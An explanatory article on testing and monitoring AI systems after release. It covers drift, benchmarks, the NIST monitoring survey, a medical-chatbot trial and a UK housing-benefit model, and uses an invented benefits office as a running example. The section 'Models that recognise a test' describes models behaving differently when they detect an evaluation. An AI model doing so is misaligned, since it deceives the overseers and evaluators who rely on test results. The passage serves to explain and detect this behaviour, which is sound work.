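# Continuous domain-specific testing and feedback for AI systems after release

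## What it means to keep testing an AI system after release

Continuous testing of an AI system after release means repeatedly measuring how well the system does its job once an organisation depends on it, and correcting any faults this reveals. It also includes reports from users, staff and people affected by the system's decisions, because these reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. Much of the technical literature calls this practice *post-deployment monitoring*, while *continuous evaluation* refers only to the repeated measurement. A *pre-deployment test* is an evaluation done before release. Systems that passed such tests still go wrong in use because the cases, users, setting or model change. A *deployment failure* is harmful or substandard performance in real work, whatever the earlier tests showed.

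### The model and the system around it

A model is a trained piece of software that turns an input into an output, such as a claim form into a yes or no, or a question into a paragraph. An organisation using one adds written instructions (prompts), documents for it to search, tools it may operate, limits on what it may do, and people who read the output. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, calls this whole assembly a "configured system" and argues that a decision to deploy always concerns the assembly. For example, a language model with excellent test scores may sit behind an approval step that staff click through without reading. The recitals to the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, make much the same distinction, treating a model as a system only once it has further components, such as a user interface.

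Who tests what depends partly on the distinction between a model and a system. The *developer* builds the model or system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its work. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that regulators want to give model providers and system providers separate duties, although the definitions of "model" and "system" are still disputed. For health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and product stability, and that deployers check whether the clinical workflow around the product is safe.

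A test result applies only to one configuration on one date. If the supplier replaces the model or the deployer rewrites the prompt, the old result describes a system that no longer exists. Srivastava proposes attaching to each piece of evidence a record of the configuration, an expiry date and a list of what the evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Srivastava says the proposal has not yet been empirically validated.

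### An invented example: the benefits office

The following example, used throughout, is invented, and its figures are round. A benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. An AI system reads each file and drafts a decision, which a caseworker then issues or changes. Claims come in three types, and the system handles some types better than others.

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Claims a month | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts a month |
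|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 7,000 | 97% | 210 |
| Variable income | 20% | 2,000 | 93% | 140 |
| Self-employed | 10% | 1,000 | 85% | 150 |
| All claims | 100% | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |

Overall accuracy is the average of the three rates, each weighted by its share of the claims:

0.70 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.95

Self-employed people make 10% of the claims but receive 30% of the wrong drafts, which the 95% figure does not show. The table also includes information about which drafts are wrong. A real office would have to work to get this information, because a wrong draft looks just like a right one until somebody works out what the decision should have been.

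### Ground truth, benchmark, baseline and threshold

*Ground truth* is the answer that people accept as correct for a case and use to score the system's output. In the benefits office, it is the decision a qualified caseworker reaches on the full file under the rules in force. A live claim that a caseworker has decided this way is a *checked case*. Checking takes staff time, so an office will only ever check a fraction of its claims.

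A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. A *domain-specific benchmark* takes its tasks from one field of work. For the office, it might consist of several hundred past claims, each with a settled decision. Because the claims stay the same, a lower score in June than in January suggests that the system has changed, although a small difference may be chance, since language models can give different outputs for the same input. The fixed set also leaves out new kinds of claim arriving at the office, which can be found only by looking at live cases.

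The *baseline* is the performance that the organisation accepted at release, here 95% overall and 97%, 93% and 85% by type. The *threshold* is the departure from the baseline that triggers action. The Drift Detection Method, a widely used algorithm, uses both. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) explains that the algorithm tracks a model's error rate and takes the lowest level so far as its baseline. It issues a warning when the current rate, plus its standard deviation, reaches two standard deviations above that low point, and declares drift at three. An office could choose other margins, but tight ones produce false alarms and loose ones let errors accumulate before anybody looks.

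### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change over time, and the literature describes it with a little probability notation. Let x stand for a case as the system receives it, for example a claim form with its payslips, and y for the right answer to that case. Then p(x) describes how common each kind of case is. The expression p(y|x), which one reads as "the probability of y given x", describes which answer is right once the particulars of the case are known. The two multiply to give the full picture of cases and their right answers:

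p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

If the left-hand side changes between one month and another, at least one factor on the right must have changed.

*Input drift* is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs. For example, if a large employer closes and former staff set up on their own, self-employed claims may rise above their previous tenth of the total. The rules haven't changed, so each claim has the same right answer it would have had last year. *Concept drift* is a change in p(y|x), the distribution of right answers for a given input. For example, if Parliament changes how the office must count irregular earnings, the office may have to approve a claim in April that it should have refused in March.

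*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a program that sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant for a reader who is looking for a flat. When a new editor changes the style of the articles, the inputs drift, but articles about dwellings are still the relevant ones. Then the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday. The same articles keep coming, but the correct label for each has flipped, and studying the articles would not reveal the change.

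*Performance drift* is a change in how often, or how badly, the system is wrong. Its simplest measure, the error rate, is a sum over all kinds of case:

error rate = sum over x of p(x) × (chance that the output for x is wrong)

Input drift alters the weights in this sum. More self-employed claims would push the office's accuracy below 95% even if the system did as well as before on every type of claim, and a run of standard claims would raise accuracy without any improvement in the system. Concept drift alters the second term, because outputs that used to be right become wrong. A new version of the model also alters the second term, even if the claims and the rules stay the same.

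Choosing what to monitor is difficult because each option has a drawback. Monitoring a system's inputs does not require knowing the right answers, but as Bayram and colleagues note, changes in the inputs do not always affect performance, so this can raise false alarms. Monitoring the error rate raises an alarm only when performance suffers, but it requires learning the right answers promptly, which is impossible in many settings. Gama and colleagues add that drift can be sudden, as when a factory replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, or gradual, as when a sensor wears out. They do not count a single anomalous reading as drift.

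The technical literature uses other names for these changes. Bayram and colleagues collected terms from two decades of work and found that many referred to the same change, while some referred to several. Input drift, for example, is also called covariate shift, virtual drift and sampling shift. *Frouros* (2022), a paper on a software library for detecting drift, calls it data drift. Many authors also use "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y), which is broader than the meaning used here.

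### The loop from measurement to tested correction

Measurement is useful only as part of a *feedback loop*, in which evidence of failures in use reaches people who can correct the system, and they then test the correction.

It begins by choosing what to measure. Counting errors is the obvious course, but errors differ in what they cost. Srivastava splits the expected loss from a given kind of failure into a product: the chance that the system fails, times the chance that the failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, times the average severity of that harm. A wrong draft that a caseworker catches costs some minutes. One that goes out as a refusal may cost a household its rent. The office therefore decides to record accuracy for each type of claim separately, and to count wrongful refusals apart from other errors. (Srivastava also stresses that harm can come about with no technical failure,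 through misuse or through a system doing just what its designers intended, so an error count never covers everything.)

The next step is measurement. Each month a qualified caseworker decides a sample of live claims without seeing the system's drafts, and a technician reruns the benchmark. In May the sample shows accuracy on self-employed claims well below the 85% baseline and past the threshold. A problem has been detected, but nobody yet knows the cause.

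The checkers start their diagnosis with the benchmark score, which has not changed, so the model itself has probably not deteriorated. They then compare the wrong drafts and find that nearly all involve an allowance that changed in April. This is concept drift, and it did not show up in the benchmark because the settled decisions used there date from before April and are now wrong.

To correct the error, the office replaces the outdated guidance that the system looks up, and in the meantime sends self-employed claims straight to staff. It then has to test the change, since a fix for one type of claim can cause errors in another. It updates the benchmark's answers, adds the claims that failed, and runs the altered system on the full set. After that it may run the system in *shadow mode*, on real claims but without affecting anyone's decision. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes how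 technical teams release a new version in shadow mode or to a small part of the traffic, then use the monitored figures to decide whether to release it more widely or return to the old version. A written guide, or runbook, already states who is in charge and what the fallback is, and the team logs each response with the signal that prompted it.

Testing after release is a repeating cycle, and the measures may change from one round to the next. *CIRCLE* (2026), an evaluation framework, describes the steps as observe, interpret, diagnose and act, and uses the findings to help design the next evaluation.

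Gama and colleagues give a shorter version for programs that learn from a stream of data: predict, diagnose, update. The program makes a prediction, receives the true answer some time later, computes its loss and retrains itself. An office that buys in a language model usually can't work this way, because it gets the true answer only if somebody pays for it, and it may depend on another company to make the correction.

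### Where the practice comes from

Engineers monitored ordinary software in service long before they monitored AI. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace this history through DevOps, a way of working that combines developing software with running it and builds automated tests into the whole process. The software field was coalescing around DevOps by 2008. MLOps later applied the idea to machine learning, and firms have since proposed "LLMOps" for language models and "AgentOps" for AI agents. Rao and colleagues judge that the DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require. The benefits system can be wrong 500 times a month without any fault appearing in its logs, whereas ordinary software mostly fails visibly, with a crash or an error message.

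Research on drift developed separately, among statisticians and computer scientists. Gama and colleagues cite work on concept drift from 1986. Several of the field's methods adapt statistical process control, which factories also use to monitor the quality of their output.

### What NIST found in 2026

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) is the broadest recent survey of testing AI systems after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026, when US federal policy already required agencies to monitor some of their AI. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 participants at the third. (Those figures add up to 216, though Rao and colleagues elsewhere put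 the total above 250.) The team also read 87 papers that either described monitoring in real use or advanced ways of measuring deployed systems. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers the same way.

Six categories of monitoring came out of this. The right-hand column applies them to the invented office.

| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | In the benefits office |
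|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Are the drafts still correct, for each type of claim? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do drafts arrive on time, without outages? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Do caseworkers understand the drafts and catch the bad ones? |
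| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a claimant hide text in a document that steers the decision? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does each refusal meet the legal duty to give reasons? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do eligible people stop applying? |

The main conclusion is that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are "nascent". On functionality, participants seemed more troubled by how to measure than by what to measure. They lacked baselines, thresholds, good ground truth and dependable ways to detect drift. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting the subject. Responsibility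 was also unsettled, and one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

This evidence comes from opinion and published literature. The hosts took notes but made no recordings, the two smaller workshops were by invitation, and the literature review covered papers only up to June 2025. The survey is therefore a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but it does not test whether any given method works. NIST's own guidance on how to test AI systems was still appearing in draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a NIST draft from January 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, released as a draft for comment that August, presents a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own needs.

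There is also no agreed answer on how often to measure. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo on US defence, finds no consensus and recommends that the Department of Defense study intervals according to risk. If the benefits office measures too rarely to notice a drop in accuracy, each percentage point lost adds 100 wrong drafts a month.

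## Why tests before release miss failures in use

Testers observe a system under arranged conditions before release and predict how it will do in real work. Rao and colleagues consider such tests valuable but note that most take place in controlled environments, which leave out the changing and varied interactions of real use. The prediction can be wrong because the test cases were unrepresentative from the start, because a model behaves differently under test, or because the cases, users, setting or model later change.

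### One-off and ongoing evaluation compared

| | Test before release | Continuous evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the system good enough to put to use? | Is it still good enough for the work it does now? |
| Cases | Past or invented cases that the testers chose | Live cases as they arrive, plus a benchmark |
| Thing tested | Usually the model, sometimes the system around it | Ideally the whole workflow, including the staff |
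| Ground truth | Known before the test starts | Known only once somebody checks the case, or a later event reveals the answer |
| Testers | Mostly the developer, sometimes an outside evaluator | Mostly the deployer, with evidence from users, regulators and researchers |

These are tendencies, and a careful deployer may well test the whole workflow before release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, relate who tests a system to how much of it they can see. A developer's teams can inspect the model's internals and training data. Trusted outside auditors usually get partial access, and regulators get partial or full access. Independent researchers and ordinary users can only supply inputs and look at outputs, but they often see behaviour that never came up in controlled tests. An office that buys its model sees little more of the internals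 than a user does, but it holds the case files and can work out which outputs were wrong.

Testing the model and testing the workflow can give very different results. In the invented benefits office a caseworker sees every draft before it goes out, so the share of wrong decisions depends on the caseworkers too:

wrong decisions = (wrong drafts × share the caseworkers miss) + (right drafts × share the caseworkers spoil)

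Suppose the office issues 10,000 decisions a month and caseworkers wrongly change 1% of the correct drafts. If they miss 20% of the wrong drafts, the error rate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195, or 195 wrong decisions a month. If they are rushed and miss 80%, it is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0495, or 495 wrong decisions. With no caseworkers, the office would issue 500. A test of the drafts alone gives 95% accuracy in all three cases.

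### Cases that do not match the work

Testers use the cases they can get. For the benefits office these would be closed files with a settled decision, which leaves out claims still under appeal and probably favours the easy ones. Suppose that 90% of the test claims are standard, 8% involve variable income and 2% come from self-employed people. With the same accuracy on each type as before, the system would score

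0.90 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.93 + 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.964

The office would then expect about 360 wrong drafts a month and get 500. If the test set held 1,000 claims, only 20 would be from self-employed people, and the system would get about three of those wrong, which is too few to judge how well it handles such claims.

An office that knows its real mix of claims can easily correct part of this by reweighting the results by type, which recovers the 95%. Reweighting does not help with kinds of claim that are missing from the test, and the 20 self-employed claims would still give a poor estimate. It also cannot make a result from one place hold in another. A widely used model for predicting sepsis did worse at new hospitals, as a later section describes.

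Commercial pressure can make the mismatch worse. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that competition pushes developers to release often and aim for top scores on existing benchmarks, rather than do the slower work of studying how a system behaves over time. They also observe that evaluators often overlook how the developer collected the training data and how well it represents different social groups.

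### People who use the system differently from testers

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial that measured what language models know separately from what members of the public can get out of them (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, worked on medical scenarios from a set of ten. They had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Doctors wrote the scenarios, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). One was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another was about a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted.

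The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios to the models directly, with no participant in between. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's news release, gives these results:

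| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified relevant conditions | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or choosing what to do. They scored more than 60 percentage points lower than the models alone at identifying conditions, and more than 12 points lower at choosing what to do. Even on their own, the models were far worse at choosing an action than at naming a condition, so a test of medical knowledge would have overstated their usefulness even before patients were involved.

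Some of the loss occurred during the conversations. The researchers read 30 of the exchanges and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. According to the University of Oxford, users often did not know what information the model needed and struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and usually little else, whereas a person with a headache has to work out that the speed of its onset matters and then mention it.

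Even trained professionals do not necessarily perform better with a capable model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model performed strongly alone.

The Oxford-led trial has limits as evidence about real use. Participants made decisions for a character in a written scenario, and people may describe their own symptoms better, or worse if they are frightened. The three models tested are also well behind those available in late 2026. A newer model that asked better questions might lose less accuracy when it has to get the facts from a user. More medical knowledge alone would have done little to help the models identify conditions, though, because they already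 did so in 94.9% of cases when given all the facts.

### A changing world: the UK housing-benefit model

A test on real cases with real staff avoids many of these problems, but it still describes only the period when it ran. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran such a test for a model that selects Housing Benefit claims for review. Local councils administer this benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. Each month DWP sends every council a file that ranks its live claims by the probability that the claimant's circumstances have changed. The council then does a full case review of claims near the top, in which it goes through the evidence, asks the claimant for more and recalculates the award.

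Because each review establishes what the award should be, it produces a checked case. The share of correct flags, which statisticians call precision, is then simple to compute:

share of correct flags = reviews that changed the award ÷ all reviews of flagged claims

DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, reports a 2019 pilot in which 16 councils reviewed claims that the model had rated as high or medium risk. The award changed in 64% of the high-risk reviews and 22% of the medium-risk ones. DWP concluded that the model was a good predictor and funded up to 200,000 reviews across the country over the following six months.

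Live use produced a much lower figure than the pilot. After three years, only about one review in three had found a claimant on the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Big Brother Watch is a British civil liberties group that opposes this kind of profiling, and it obtained the data from DWP. The group's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* puts the share at 34%. It gives the pilot result as 68% and describes those cases as overpayments, whereas DWP reported 64% and counted any change to the award. On either pilot figure, the share roughly halved.

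Big Brother Watch (2025) told Parliament that 200,000 people had come under suspicion despite doing nothing wrong. In its longer account, the group reports that almost 380,000 people on the right amount were flagged over three years, 200,000 more than expected. The arithmetic supports the longer account. If 380,000 reviews make up the 66% that changed nothing, councils carried out about 576,000 in all. At the 68% success rate, about 184,000 would have changed nothing, roughly 196,000 fewer. A lower success rate also raises the cost of finding each award that needs changing. DWP paid councils £21.43 a review, so a changed award cost about £33 to find at the pilot's rate and £63 at the live one.

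The reason the share fell must be inferred, but a later DWP circular, *A5/2022* (2022), describes several conditions that could have contributed. The model predicts a change of circumstances, which may not alter the award. DWP acknowledged that claims from supported and temporary accommodation score as high risk although the changes may have little effect on the benefit. Councils could also skip anyone they had reviewed in the past 12 months and move further down the list, where correct flags are presumably rarer.

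The pilot's own figures give an idea of how much that second condition could explain. Let w be the proportion of live reviews that resembled the pilot's high-risk group, and suppose the rest resembled its medium-risk group:

0.64w + 0.22(1 − w) = 0.34, which gives w ≈ 0.29

The mix of claims could explain the whole fall only if about seven in ten live reviews were as unpromising as the pilot's medium-risk ones. That seems high for a scheme that directs councils to the highest scores first, so something else probably changed too. Earlier reviews may have contributed, because a review brings a claim up to date and leaves fewer unreported changes for the next year's review to find. The pandemic, which delayed the national launch until October 2020, may also have changed claimants' circumstances. The number of councils taking part also rose, from 16 in the pilot to 267 in the first year.

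DWP evaluated the first year using estimates of past overpayments, future overpayments prevented, overpayments that councils would have recovered anyway, and underpayments. It found that, despite variation between councils, the scheme "had delivered as intended". This is consistent with the fall in correct flags, because reviews that find an error one time in three may still pay for themselves if the errors are large. But all four estimates measure money owed or overpaid, not the burden on a person who gathers bank statements and payslips only to learn that the award was right. In mid-2025, DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 6/2025* (2025) still asked councils to use the initiative to focus on the areas of greatest loss.

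The pilot had real claims, real council staff and sound ground truth, which is more than most tests before release have, but its result was a poor guide to the next three years. DWP collected review outcomes from councils' regular data returns, so an analyst could have tracked the monthly share of correct flags and compared it with the pilot's 64%.

People may also change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, or find uses for it that nobody planned, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out. For example, an advice charity might notice that the benefits office's system handles one way of describing irregular earnings better than others, and recommend that wording to its clients. The inputs would then drift because the system was in use, which no test on past claims could have shown.

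### Changes to the model and its surroundings

Changes much smaller than a new model version can also make a test result out of date. Suppose the benefits office buys new scanning software that reads the columns of some payslips in the wrong order. The model and its instructions have not changed since the test, but the text the model receives from those payslips now gives the tax deducted as the wage. A test that feeds clean text straight into the model would still produce the same good score.

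Rao and colleagues note that current benchmarks do not measure cases in which a model is part of a larger workflow. Vadlamani and colleagues add that a deployed system may draw on data sources and other automated systems outside its owner's control. Repairs also produce systems that the original testers never saw, because an organisation that finds a fault in a live system rarely has time to retrain the model from scratch and instead patches what it can.

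### Outputs that vary

Language models' outputs vary, usually because the software picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Suppose the system drafts a certain kind of claim correctly nine times in ten. A tester who runs one such claim once will probably see a correct draft and may conclude the system can handle it. If ten households send in claims like it, the chance that all ten get a correct draft is about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power), assuming the runs are independent.

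Variation between runs weakens any assurance about a particular case, such as a claim from a family that faces eviction. It has little effect on the average over a large test set, where lucky passes and unlucky failures tend to cancel out. Testers usually deal with it by running the same case many times. A system that fails one time in ten would pass all 20 runs of a claim only 12% of the time, so the tester would very likely notice the problem. But a system that fails one time in 200 would pass all 20 about 90% of the time, so the tester would probably miss it.

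Small differences in wording can also change an AI system's answer, even if the system always gives the same output for the same text. The University of Oxford reports that slight variations in participants' questions led to very different answers. A tester who tries only one version of a question therefore can't be sure how the system will answer the thousands of other versions the public will send.

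### Models that recognise a test

Tests before release can also miss failures if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Rao and colleagues report that some models can detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in deployment.

Test cases can contain clues that they are tests, such as names that sound invented, unusually tidy files, or questions that resemble a published exam. If a model's behaviour depends on these clues, its failure rate in testing can differ from its failure rate in use, which is the rate the deployer needs to know. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of cases that look like tests and 2% of cases that look real. Testing it on ten thousand more artificial cases would reduce the sampling error in the 0.1% estimate but would not reveal the 2% rate.

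Other industries have had the same problem. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's "dieselgate" scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but a language model could come to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, for instance if training rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that resemble tests.

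How much it matters if a model can detect a test depends on the test's purpose. It is probably a minor concern for the accuracy of benefit drafts, because there is no obvious reason why training would have made a model draft artificial claims better than real ones. It matters much more when a developer wants to know whether a model will deceive its users or get round its controls, because a good result is weak evidence if the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

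Shadow mode removes many of the clues that a system is being tested, because the system receives real cases in their usual form. If the system only reads files and writes drafts, the input may contain nothing that marks the run as a trial. Agents that act through tools are harder to test this way, because their actions have no real effect in shadow mode, which is itself a clue. After release, an evaluator can compare records of live behaviour with the test results. A gap between them could have causes other than the system recognising the test, but it would at least show that the test results are not a reliable guide to live behaviour.

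### The case for relying on tests before release

Monitoring after release usually finds a failure only after it has reached someone. Suppose a fault in the benefits system causes 100 wrongful refusals a month, and the office needs six weeks to collect a sample, check it and confirm the problem. By then the system will have wrongly refused about 150 households. The office can pay them what it owes, but it cannot give back a tenancy that a family has lost in the meantime. For worse harms, such as a model giving someone workable help with a weapon, it would be indefensible to wait for several failures in live use before acting. The aim there is to prevent the first failure, which only work before release can do.

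The Oxford-led trial also supports this side of the argument. It was a controlled experiment with invented patients, and a developer could run one like it before releasing a medical chatbot. Developers could therefore have found much of the gap between the models' scores and their users' decisions before release by testing with people. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares the testing that AI systems need to the clinical trials that new medicines must go through. But drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, because even a large trial is too small and too short to reveal all of them.

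A staged rollout, in which the deployer starts with a small share of the work, limits the number of people whom an early failure can harm. It also limits what the deployer can learn. Suppose the benefits office starts with 5% of its claims, or 500 a month, and that a serious fault affects one claim in 2,000. The chance that the fault occurs at least once in the first month is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 0.22

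The office would need about 6,000 claims, a full year at that pace, for a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once, and somebody would still have to notice it. At full volume, the same fault would occur about five times a month.

Simulation lets developers test far more cases at little cost and with no risk to the public. Developers now commonly test AI agents against a second language model that plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with users' requests. The agent and the tasks stayed the same, so the differences came from the users. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong, and these habits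 can change how often the agent succeeds. The language models also often rated the agent's work more generously than people did.

Participants in the medical trial had trouble in exactly these respects. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated interactions did not predict the problems real users had.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias from simulated users varies, which makes it harder to correct. The study compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the benchmark's retail tasks. The agent's success rate moved by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. Simulation underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. It was least reliable as a stand-in for speakers of Indian English and African American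 Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on it would know least about how well the agent served those groups. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* still recommends simulation for quick, repeatable experiments and for comparing models, provided that developers check claims about real users with real people.

Better tests before release would therefore catch many failures that now reach the public, and they are essential where harms are irreversible. But they cannot cover what changes after release. DWP in effect rolled out its housing-benefit scheme in stages, first to 16 councils and later to the rest of the country, and the pilot's success rate did not last.

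## Building a benchmark from real work and running it again

Most deployers have no regular supply of checked answers like the review results that councils sent to DWP. A benchmark made from past cases is an easier way to find out whether a system has changed, because most of the work is in building it. Experts settle each answer once, and the office can then rerun the cases as often as it likes.

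### Deciding which errors matter

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka et al., 2026) describes how the City of Amsterdam chose what to measure in language models. It set up an advisory board of nine officials, including AI project managers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. Seven of them rated ten values from 1 to 5. Six gave inclusion a 5, and five gave factuality a 5. In discussion, members said they could accept a model that failed to answer if it was honest about its limits. The team therefore measured honesty separately, and its tests of more than 30 models showed that a model could be good on facts but poor at admitting what it didn't know.

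The result depends on who is asked. When 429 users of the city's internal chat assistant answered similar questions, they put quality and factuality far ahead of inclusion and sustainability. Samson and colleagues used this survey mostly to check that nothing crucial was missing, and they recommend giving users more weight in future. They consulted only people who worked inside the city administration, not the residents who receive its letters.

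*CIRCLE* describes a longer process for turning a concern into a measurement. The name stands for its six stages: contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Its running example is a chatbot for schools. Evaluators first ask school leaders, teachers and the community what worries them, and define the concern as a concept. In this example the concept is "over-reliance", which means that teachers and pupils defer to the chatbot when they should judge for themselves. The evaluators then design tests to detect over-reliance. A large and varied group of people, including some who normally avoid AI, tries the system. Analysts score what happened, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. They discuss the results with the people who raised the concern, and keep tracking the same behaviour after release.

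The classroom example is an illustration, not a trial, so nobody yet knows whether the extra effort leads to better decisions. *CIRCLE* acknowledges that its process is slower and more expensive than scripted tests and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a November 2026 proposal whose authors nearly all work at Google, starts from "critical user journeys". Each describes a user, a goal and a series of steps, such as a clinician using AI to draft a discharge summary. The evaluator then asks what could go wrong with accuracy (an invented fact), safety (a missed allergy) and usefulness (a muddled timeline). The proposal combines three testing methods. Questions with fixed answers are inexpensive and repeatable but unlike real work. A *model judge*, a language model that scores another system's outputs, can mark free text in bulk. Expert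 review is closest to real conditions but slow. The proposal is based on its authors' experience and includes no experiment comparing the methods.

The benefits office could borrow from all of these. It could ask caseworkers, appeals staff and a local advice charity which errors do the most damage. They might name wrongful refusals, awards that are too low, overpayments that claimants must later repay, and letters that give the wrong reason for a decision.

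### Choosing the cases

The office draws its claims at random from recent months, because the cases staff remember are usually the odd ones. It includes claims that somebody later reopened, which tend to be hard. The number of claims determines how precise the score can be. For accuracy p on n randomly chosen cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 400 claims and 95% accuracy, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400) = 0.021, or about 2.1 points either way. But only about 40 of the 400 claims will come from self-employed people, and at 85% accuracy the margin for that group is about 11 points. A fall from 85% to 75% in that group would mean 100 more wrong drafts a month, and the office could mistake it for random variation.

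The solution is to make self-employed claims a larger share of the test set than they are of the caseload. The table compares a proportional set of 400 claims with a set of 500 that contains 200 self-employed claims.

| Type of claim | Proportional set | Margin (points) | Set with extra self-employed claims | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 280 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.4 |
| Variable income | 80 | 5.6 | 100 | 5.0 |
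| Self-employed | 40 | 11.1 | 200 | 4.9 |
| All, weighted by share of caseload | 400 | 2.1 | 500 | 2.0 |

The system would get about 457 of these 500 claims right, a raw score of 91.4%, because the set has so many hard claims. Reweighting by type brings the estimate back to 95%.

The office must also remove personal data. Names, addresses and account numbers are easy to take out, but a rare occupation in a small village can still identify somebody. The office can disguise dates by moving every date in a file by the same number of days, which preserves the gaps between them. But if this moves a claim across the April rule change, the right answer may be different. A caseworker therefore has to confirm that the answer still follows from the edited file.

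Synthetic cases avoid the privacy problem. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 pairs of questions and answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. The model wrote for invented people of different ages, incomes and regions, and imitated the style of real posts on forums such as Reddit. Three people checked the same 100 pairs, less than half a per cent of the total. Even if they had found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or roughly 660 wrong answers. Such a benchmark tests whether a model knows published guidance, but not whether it can decide a claim from a messy file.

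### Settling the answers and the scoring

Two caseworkers decide each claim independently, without seeing the system's draft. Suppose that on 100 claims they both approve 80, both refuse 8 and disagree on 12. They agree 88% of the time, but much of that would happen by chance, because each of them approves 86% of claims. A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

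Chance agreement here is 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 0.50, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* notes that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. A third caseworker can settle most disputes. If the experts still disagree, the office may accept either answer. Dropping every disputed claim would make the benchmark easier and inflate the score.

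Some answers are simple enough for a program to check. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* gives an example from SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. The question is about the maximum benefit for a single person, and a response passes if it contains "$292". Checking a letter that explains a refusal requires a *rubric*, a list of points that a good letter must contain and mistakes it must avoid.

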